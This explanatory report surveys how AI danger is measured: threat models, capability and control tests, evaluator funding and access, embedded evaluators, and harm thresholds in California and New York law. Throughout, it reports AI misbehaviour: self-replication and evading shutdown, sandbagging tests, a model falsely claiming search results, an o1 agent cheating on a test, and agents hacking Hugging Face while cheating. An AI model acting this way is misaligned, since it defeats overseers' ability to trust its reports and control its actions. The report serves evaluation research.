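# Measuring How Dangerous an AI System Is: Criteria, Methods and the Projects Working on Them

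## What it means to measure the danger of an AI system

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence test their models for dangerous abilities, and government institutes and small independent groups run their own tests, but there is no agreed way to turn the results into a measure of how dangerous a model is. Such a measure would have to show whether a model is too dangerous in a given setting, since a model on an isolated laboratory machine can do less damage than the same model once anyone can download it. Outsiders would also have to be able to check the result, because the company that builds a model earns money from releasing it.

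The harms considered here are rare and very large, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a model's help, an attack that shuts down a power grid, or AI systems that people can no longer switch off. Road engineers can count crashes and drug regulators can count side effects, but these catastrophes are too destructive to count and adjust to afterwards. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, chiefly tests of what a model can do and arguments about how that ability could lead to harm.

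### The basic terms

The everyday word "danger" covers several things that have to be distinguished when measuring it, including hazard and risk. A cylinder of chlorine is as poisonous in an empty field as it is beside a school, so the hazard is the same in both places. The risk is higher beside the school because a leak there would hurt more people. An alarm and a locked door lower the risk but leave the gas as poisonous as before.

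A comparable case in AI is autonomous replication, which the testing group ARC Evals (now METR) took as its first subject. An AI capable of this could keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

| Term | Meaning | Chlorine cylinder | Model that might copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something that could cause harm, whatever the chance that it does | Poisonous gas under pressure | A model whose copies could spread beyond anyone's control |
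| Capability | What a system can do when it has good tools, prompts and enough computing power | How much gas can escape, and how far it can drift | Whether the model can earn money, rent a server and start a copy there |
| Propensity | How often a system does something when nobody has asked it to | How often the valve leaks by itself | How often the model starts a copy unasked |
| Safeguard | Anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe | Gas alarm, locked door | Protection against theft of the model, monitoring of its actions |
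| Exposure | The people and things that the harm could reach | Swimmers and neighbours | The people and computer systems that runaway copies could affect |
| Risk | The probability of a harm taken together with its severity | The chance of a serious leak in a year, and the injuries it would cause | The chance that copies spread in a year, and the damage they would do |

The danger of an AI model is harder to measure than that of a chemical such as chlorine, which a chemist can weigh and compare with a known lethal dose. Models have no equivalent measure. In 80,000 Hours' 2023 interview *How AI could take over the world*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, called whether a model has dangerous capabilities "a fuzzy question". The answer depends on the wording of the prompt and the tools the model can use, so a new tool can make an old model more dangerous. A sufficiently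 capable model might also recognise a test and underperform on it.

### The parts of a measure

A complete measure of an AI system's danger has six parts, each building on the one before it. ARC Evals' early work on replication illustrates what each part involves.

1. Harm: the kind of damage that counts, and how much of it. ARC Evals had in view a global catastrophe from AI systems whose goals conflict with a thriving civilisation.
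2. Threat model: a step-by-step account of how a system could lead to that harm. In Karnofsky's version, a model earns money through phishing scams or ordinary online piecework, rents server space, installs itself there and has the copy earn more. None of this requires breaking into a computer, and a person could set it going on purpose.
3. Threshold: the level at which the verdict changes. Barnes and Chan (2023), in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, the slides for a conference talk, placed it where somebody could induce a model to replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". They allowed for fine-tuning, a short course of extra training that improves a model at particular tasks.
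4. Test: the procedure that shows on which side of the threshold a model falls. ARC Evals gave models component tasks, such as installing a language model on a server.
5. Estimate of risk: the step from a test result to a probability and a severity. ARC Evals offered no figure. It relied on a "safety argument", namely that a model which cannot replicate is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That reasoning runs in one direction only, since a model that passes the test poses some further, unknown amount of risk.
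6. Consequence: what the developer has to do once a model crosses the threshold. ARC Evals suggested strong protection against theft, close monitoring, and evidence that the model consistently behaves as its users and developers intend.

A test can produce a precise number without showing how dangerous a model is. Barnes and Chan discussed a persuasion test, attributed to the researcher Richard Ngo, in which a participant receives $100 and the model tries to talk them into handing it over. The test is simple to run and could measure how many dollars the model obtains, but nobody could say what amount should be the threshold for danger. They had a similar doubt about automated tests of whether models seek power or resist shutdown, which were very cheap to run, but it was "somewhat unclear what to do with results".

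A measure, meaning a number together with a way of getting it, becomes a standard when several parties agree to use it. If two developers set their own thresholds and run their own tests, both can truthfully report that their models stayed below the line, but a reader cannot tell which model is more dangerous. Karnofsky used "standard" more broadly in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety*, a notice from February 2023. He described AI safety standards as documented expectations that developers will not build or deploy systems that pose too much risk to the world, with a systematic evaluation regime to judge the risk. This description includes both a measure and an agreement to act on it. He expected companies to enforce the standards on themselves at first, and thought governments might do so later.

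### Where the idea came from

Karnofsky had argued for "standards and monitoring" in a series of essays in 2022 and 2023. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes, he wrote that every AI project feels the need to stay ahead of the others, so none wants to slow down alone. Requirements that applied equally to all of them would change their incentives. He gave the Clean Air Act as a comparison. A manufacturer might not voluntarily delay a product to reduce pollution, but once the law requires it, reducing pollution becomes part of making a profit. He imagined that the leading companies would commit not to build or deploy a system unless they could convincingly show it was safe, that newer companies would follow under pressure from employees and investors, and that governments would eventually write similar principles into regulations and treaties.

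The argument depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Karnofsky said in the 80,000 Hours interview that companies would have strong commercial reasons to make their systems safe if the tests detected danger where it existed. If the tests were poor, the same commercial pressure would lead companies to build models that passed them, whether or not the models were safe.

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Jobs that can help with the most important century* listed the development of safety standards among projects that either did not exist or were "in very embryonic stages", though he knew of some early work at AI companies and nonprofits. In an interview, he called standards and monitoring the least developed of the four approaches he favoured for reducing AI risk. The essay set out questions that this work would have to answer. What observations could show that AI systems are becoming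 dangerous? Why do people believe that today's systems are not dangerous, what exactly are those systems unable to do, and how will anyone know when that has changed? How should developers restrict a dangerous system, and what would they have to demonstrate before loosening the restrictions?

Karnofsky advised ARC Evals and is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the developers that a standard would bind. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, he later joined Anthropic to help design its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on when a model needs stronger safeguards.

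A few months of closer work made Karnofsky more cautious about what a standard could specify. An outside auditor has to be skilled at working with a model to find out what it can do, but the developer knows the model far better and may have several versions of it. Rules about the next model are also hard to write. A draft standard might forbid a developer to build a bigger system once the present one shows early signs of danger, but "bigger" has no clear meaning when systems also improve through better algorithms, better tools, longer inputs and further training. Karnofsky concluded that the field was not ready for a standard that prescribed exact practices, and that companies might have to begin by proposing their own tests. Developers have since written policies that do this. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, a later essay on Cold Takes, he treated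 company policies as early versions of a standard and added that he did not think self-enforcement was good enough in the long run.

Karnofsky worried most about the objection that standards would slow careful developers while careless ones raced ahead. He suggested letting a developer proceed with a dangerous system if it could show that somebody else was about to build one anyway. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the most reckless company would then set the pace for everyone. Karnofsky answered that a rule that makes careful developers wait until a rival has caught up can hardly leave the world worse off than no rule. That seems right, but it also implies that a voluntary standard weakens with every capable developer that doesn't adopt it.

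Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, presented the more practical half of the programme at an effective altruism conference in February 2023. The plan on her slides was to "get really good" at judging whether a particular model, or a decision to enlarge or deploy one, was an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Standards would come afterwards. For each new generation of systems, her group would develop threat models, work out which capabilities a system would need to carry out each threat, and turn those requirements into concrete tests with thresholds. Barnes and Chan thought developers might agree to act on the results, since no developer wants a catastrophe and a promise that takes effect only if danger appears is easy to make today. They expected it to be harder to get developers to trust the auditors.

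The test put a language model inside a program that let it run commands on a server, write out its reasoning and hand subtasks to fresh copies of itself. One task was to modify that program to display how much more text the model could take in. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 started sensibly by delegating the search for the relevant code to a new copy. The search returned nothing, but the copy wrote that it seemed to have found some matches, opened the empty results file, judged the matches good and decided to summarize them. Barnes and Chan also listed cruder failures, such as shutting down the running program before starting its replacement. They noted that the model grasped the basic idea and could do many small tasks, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. A transcript like this shows why a model is not yet dangerous in one respect, but it does not provide a number that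 a second tester could reproduce.

Barnes and Chan acknowledged that the method was subjective and expensive. Staff had to simulate the outside world whenever a step would have been criminal, decide whether the model had succeeded, and sometimes help it past a mistake to see how far it was from succeeding alone. They argued that if a training run costs $100 million or more, testing deserves more than 1% of that, or over $1 million. Their only remedy for the subjectivity was detailed written instructions. Subjectivity is the more serious weakness in a standard, because an outsider cannot check a verdict that rests on the tester's discretion. The threshold also left out some threats, including models with narrow scientific skills that a person could misuse and models that are persuasive on a very large scale.

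ARC Evals similarly said on its early website that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative, had not yet fine-tuned models to overcome their weaknesses, and was unsure whether it would establish standards at all.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

The replication test measured almost only capability. Barnes and Chan regarded a model's good behaviour as "not currently very relevant" to whether it was an existential risk, because the models of the time did not behave well consistently enough to be relied on. The case for safety rested on what those models could not do. Once a model can do something dangerous, that argument no longer applies, and testers need to know what the model tends to do and whether the safeguards around it work.

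*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, divides tests into three kinds. Capability tests measure the most a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Propensity tests measure what it does by default when it could act in several ways. Control tests measure whether safety measures still work when the AI tries to get round them. "Safeguard test" is a broader term than "control test" because it also covers defences against human misuse, which Grey and Segerie treat separately.

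A capability test for replication would instruct the model to copy itself and give it every useful tool. A propensity test would give the model an ordinary job on a server where copying was possible, and count how often it copied itself anyway. A control test would instruct the model to copy itself without alerting a monitor, and measure the share of attempts the monitor missed.

Grey and Segerie note that a test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Such tests therefore cannot strictly give an upper bound on risk, although Grey and Segerie describe them that way. A failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt, or that the model did something else instead. They cite a test run in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated rather than solve the task, so the run did not show whether it could have solved it. Karnofsky had earlier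 used the term "meta-dangerous capabilities" for anything a model can do that makes its other abilities hard to know. His examples included deliberate underperformance on tests and replication, since 10,000 copies working together might manage what a single copy failed to do in the laboratory.

A test of one type can also partly measure another. To answer truthfully, a model must know the facts and report them honestly, so its truthfulness score may rise because it knows more, even if it is no more honest. Grey and Segerie report that scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating popular falsehoods, have a correlation of over 80% with general capability. They treat a correlation above 70% as a sign that a safety test may just be measuring how capable a model is.

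A good result on a control test is hard to explain. A model may fail to get past its safeguards because a physical or technical barrier stops it, because a monitor catches the attempt, or because it lacks the skill to plan one. A developer who sees only that no attempt succeeded cannot tell which explanation is right, and each has different implications for the next model. If the monitor caught the attempts, that is some evidence that the monitor is good. If the model lacked the skill, the safeguards have not faced a serious attempt, and the developer needs to find out whether they work before a more skilled model arrives.

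## The projects, their size, their money and their access to models

About a dozen organisations are working on parts of such a measure, but none has put all six parts together. Most of them are small. METR, formerly ARC Evals, lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website, besides its leaders and policy staff. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent attempt at thresholds that every developer could share, has four authors. The table lists the main projects, followed by the British and American government bodies that do similar work.

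| Project | What it is trying to define or measure | Legal form and money | Recent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents | US nonprofit; donations and a small EU contract | Review of part of Anthropic's risk report (November 2026) |
| SaferAI | How to get from a test score to an estimate of harm | French nonprofit; member of a consortium working for the European Commission | Six-step method for modelling risk (2025) |
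| CeSIA and co-authors | Minimum thresholds for all developers | French nonprofit; one co-author is at Brown University | Proposal for harmonised thresholds (July 2026) |
| SecureBio | How far models could help with biological weapons | US nonprofit | Pilot review of an Anthropic risk report (2026) |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | How developers' safety frameworks compare | Research group at the University of Oxford | Comparison of published frameworks (2025) |
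| GovAI | How limits on risk should inform limits on capability | Nonprofit, formerly part of the University of Oxford | Case for expected harm as the unit (2024) |
| Frontier Model Forum | Common practice among developers | Industry nonprofit; member companies fund it | Technical reports on its members' methods |
| Irregular | How well models can carry out cyberattacks | Company; developers pay it to test | Cyber tests of new models |
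| AI Standards Lab | Wording that standards bodies can adopt | Nonprofit | Catalogue of risks and countermeasures (2024) |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Nonprofit as of 2024 | Four-month pilot inside OpenAI (announced November 2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | What the most advanced models can do, and how well their safeguards hold | Government body; began with £100 million in 2023 | Inspect, free software for running tests |
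| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary guidelines and tests for AI security | Part of the Commerce Department; a draft bill would authorise $100 million a year | Evaluations of AI systems |

SaferAI, GovAI, the Oxford group and CeSIA work mainly from published documents. They can publish what they like without a developer's permission, but they rarely have the data to fill in their own risk models. Anterola and colleagues chose expected harm as their unit, as Leonie Koessler and colleagues at GovAI had recommended, and built on a method from Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI. They had to supply most of the values for cyberattacks themselves, as illustrative assumptions, and found too little public evidence on biological weapons to propose a number.

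METR, SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo Research test models directly or examine evidence that developers keep private. This access can make their results much more informative, but it depends on the developer's permission.

### Who pays for the work

METR is a US charity (a 501(c)(3)), according to its *Privacy Notice*, and is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to build and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. Later donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also contributed.

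METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. In an undated fundraising post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes listed this access among the conflicting incentives from which METR was "definitely not immune". She also wrote that METR would consider donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current policy on METR's website excludes all donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so it appears to have become stricter.

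Refusing the industry's money makes hiring harder. Barnes described hiring as the main constraint on METR's work, because the people who can judge a developer's safety arguments are the people developers want to employ. A charity has to compete with those salaries out of donations. METR has had some success in hiring. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) described new researchers from leading PhD programmes, contractors who had moved into full-time jobs, and an experienced chief operating officer.

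Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks AI developers should eventually pay for testing because they create the risk. He told Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, that he didn't want a world where "philanthropists effectively subsidize billion dollar companies". He also thought outside tests should be compulsory, since a developer has an interest in finding as few problems as possible.

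That proposal needs both halves, because if developers pay for tests that nobody requires, they can choose a lenient tester or stop buying tests. Irregular already works on commercial terms and has a supplier's usual interest in keeping its customers. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, can learn about its members' internal practices in ways that an outside academic cannot. But as an association of developers, it is unlikely to propose a threshold that most of its members would fail.

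### Public bodies and the Commission's contracts

Governments have far more to spend. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, several times METR's share of the Audacious grant. The American equivalent began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That discussion draft would authorise it and provide up to $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but this is a proposed limit, not the body's budget.

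Unlike those two bodies, the European Commission can impose large fines under the EU's AI Act. It has less in-house technical expertise and has bought some in. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* found in procurement records that the Commission had hired three organisations to work on "loss of control", where AI models evade human oversight. They were METR, the American testing company EquiStamp, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI. Under the contracts, which date from late 2025, they are to build tools that help officials judge how the risk from powerful models is changing. METR says its contract is a small part of its income.

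For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the Commission uses a consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety. SaferAI leads the risk modelling. This gives its method a possible route into regulation, which is rare for a proposal from a small nonprofit.

The same few organisations keep appearing in these arrangements. METR advises the European regulator, works with and takes donations from the British institute, and now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside. Its reputation explains this, but if its methods miss something, several assessments that look separate could all miss it.

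### What limits the testers

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on capability evaluation, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. It worried that governments and companies were planning to base major decisions on inadequate tests. Many tests were too easy or only loosely related to catastrophic harm. Researchers understood little about how capabilities grow or how much a model's performance would improve with better tools and prompts. Outside testers already had limited access to models, and Open Philanthropy expected tighter security to limit it further.

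Harder tests cost more. In December 2024, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI told Pillay that running an evaluation could cost $1,000 to $10,000 per model. Developers sometimes paid for this. Hobbhahn said that creating the test cost far more than running it.

Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. It also wanted suitable comparisons, in many cases with both professionals and novices who had proper tools and enough time. Longer tasks make these comparisons more expensive. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, three experts attempt each one, and their time costs $150 an hour. The human comparison costs $45,000 if each task takes two hours, and $540,000 if each takes three eight-hour days. These figures exclude the cost of writing the tasks and running a model on them.

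A test may not stay useful long enough to justify its cost. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, the available models solved about 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved about 25%. A company can recover the cost of a short-lived test by selling its models, whereas a nonprofit has to ask its donors for more money.

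Security adds further work, because anyone who tests an unreleased model holds information that rivals, criminals and foreign governments might want. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This lowers the chance of a leak, but presumably also makes it harder for colleagues to check one another's work.

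METR (2026) also reported two security incidents, neither of which did much damage. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR increased its spending on security afterwards. In an organisation of its size, security and research draw on the same money and staff time.

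One way round the problem would be to test a model without handing it over. Open Philanthropy asked for work on "verifiable model auditing", in which a developer proves a claim about its model while keeping the model secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would run an agreed test and prove mathematically that the score is correct, without revealing anything else. With a secure enclave, the test would run in a sealed part of a computer chip. Open Philanthropy thought significant breakthroughs were still necessary. It was still unclear, for example, how an auditor could confirm that the model under test was the one the company actually used.

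### How access worked before September 2026

Developers have let outsiders test unreleased models for several years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's practice back to GPT-4, and for GPT-5 the company arranged outside tests in areas such as cyberattacks, deception and long independent tasks. These arrangements did not guarantee testers access. A METR statement in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal access commitments.

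By early 2026, access was considerably deeper. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

An incident that summer showed how much outside investigators still depended on the developer's cooperation. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published in The Indian Express, describes how a planned two-day visit to OpenAI became six days over three visits. The researchers had noticed gaps in the data, and they received a more complete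 set of transcripts only on the last visit.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the resulting report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Few evaluators have said so plainly how depending on developers for access can influence their work, even when no developer pays them.

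Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release, whereas the trouble at OpenAI had begun much earlier. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. The risk also depends on things that testing the model alone cannot show, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs.

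### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access". Evaluators with this access could watch a model during training, question staff and see how the company reached its decisions.

The right to publish soon became the main point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, according to The Indian Express. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI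 denied wanting approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks.

More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions for such work.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting company, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year from each, twice what the American draft bill would authorise for the government's centre.

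Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' letter argued against other significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among an evaluator's requirements, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

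METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

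Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. A favourable review from SecureBio will be weaker evidence than one from METR, whatever the quality of the work, because readers cannot rule out that Anthropic would have blocked an unfavourable one.

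Some evidence already suggests that the arrangement with METR can produce public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact the review, and METR could say whether any redaction had mattered to its conclusions.

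OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower than the phrase "employee-like access" suggests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

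Apollo Research has one of the more detailed agreements. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Under the publication conditions that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

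Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and Apollo cannot tell from the available logs whether this is true. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot report what the employee said.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This seriously restricts an investigator who wants to learn about problems that management has missed or would rather not discuss. OpenAI answered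 that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they would do, but he also judged that the programme did not fulfil the September pledge.

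Access has improved more than Open Philanthropy expected in early 2025, at least for a few organisations at two companies, but it has also created a staffing problem. Reuters reported that the negotiators had discussed banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once. METR already has six people at Anthropic and has agreed to work at OpenAI, so under such a rule it would need a separate team for each company, drawn from a technical staff of about 25.

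Developers still choose their evaluators and negotiate what each may see. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading companies signed on 29 September, did not change this. The one-page voluntary agreement includes independent evaluation but does not say how to carry it out. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

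## How much harm counts as too much

Before measuring how dangerous an AI system is, someone has to decide which harms count, what unit to count them in, and how much is too much. A measure that counts deaths may rank models differently from one that counts dollars, and a threshold of 50 deaths covers threats that a threshold of 5,000 leaves out. California and New York have recently set such thresholds in law.

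### The line in two state laws

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's wording, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

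The central term in both is "catastrophic risk". In ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California text, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model would "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The alternative is "more than one billion dollars" in damage to property or loss of it. An analysis for the California State Assembly gives a further condition, that the harm arises "from a single incident" in which the model does one of a few listed things. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the full list:

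- The model provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". In New York, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

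This wording has some odd results. A serious injury counts for as much as a death. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would reach neither limit. On a plain reading, the definition would also exclude a cyberattack that a criminal gang ran using a model, however much damage it did, because people would be supervising the model.

New York's original version set the line at "one hundred or more people", as ETO AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* records, and prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of harm on that scale. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended law has no such prohibition, so crossing the line does not stop a release. The amendment also lowered the line. Large developers must publish how they set and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic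 risk, but they still choose those thresholds.

Developers have tended to describe much larger disasters in their own frameworks.

| Document | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, original version | Critical harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
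| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 version | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

A chemical attack that killed 500 people with a model's expert help would be about ten times the legal threshold in both states but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company that looked only for threats large enough to meet its own definition could miss some that the law covers.

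### Adding a probability

None of these lines is a limit on risk, because none includes a probability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm together. In symbols:

P(at least one event with harm ≥ S during period T) ≤ p

S is the size of the harm, T is the length of time, and p is the highest acceptable probability. For example, a regulator might require that the chance of a model contributing to an event with more than 50 deaths stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The two state laws specify S but not p or T. One developer could decide that a risk becomes "material" at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, and the definition wouldn't show which was right.

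Other industries have set all three values. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once per billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

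Such rules are risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which an organisation will accept a risk. These criteria need not contain a number. Regulators sometimes instead require the best available technology or the consent of the people exposed.

The value of p means little until the regulator has settled which dangers and what period it covers. US aerospace regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total even though the figure is about three times higher. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months would suit the business cycle of an AI company, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so its harm would fall outside that period.

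### Two risks with the same expected harm

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Suppose one model creates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 people, and another creates a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 500,000. Both come to 0.05 expected deaths a year. A standard that limits only expected deaths treats the two models alike.

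To distinguish disasters of different sizes, a standard needs a separate probability limit for each size. Engineers draw these limits as a line on an F/N diagram, which plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. The slope of the line shows how much more the regulator wants to avoid one large accident than many small ones.

The Dutch nuclear industry limits the yearly probability of an accident, and the limit falls steeply as the number of deaths increases. For an accident with 10 × N deaths, the limit is 1 in 100,000 divided by N², so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. The table applies this rule to the two models, alongside a gentler rule that starts from the same point but divides by N instead of N².

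| | Attack that kills 50 | Epidemic that kills 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Limit when dividing by N | 2 in a million | 2 in 10 billion |
| Times over that limit | 500 | 500 |
| Limit when dividing by N² | 4 in 10 million | 4 in a quadrillion |
| Times over that limit | 2,500 | 25 million |

Dividing by N gives both models the same result, as expected deaths did, but dividing by N² makes the epidemic count as 10,000 times worse. No calculation can show which rule is correct, because that depends on how much worse it is for half a million people to die at once than in separate attacks.

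Another reason to be stricter about the epidemic is that nobody can check an estimate of 1 in 10 million against experience. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths would be 5 a year instead of 0.05. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety where harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

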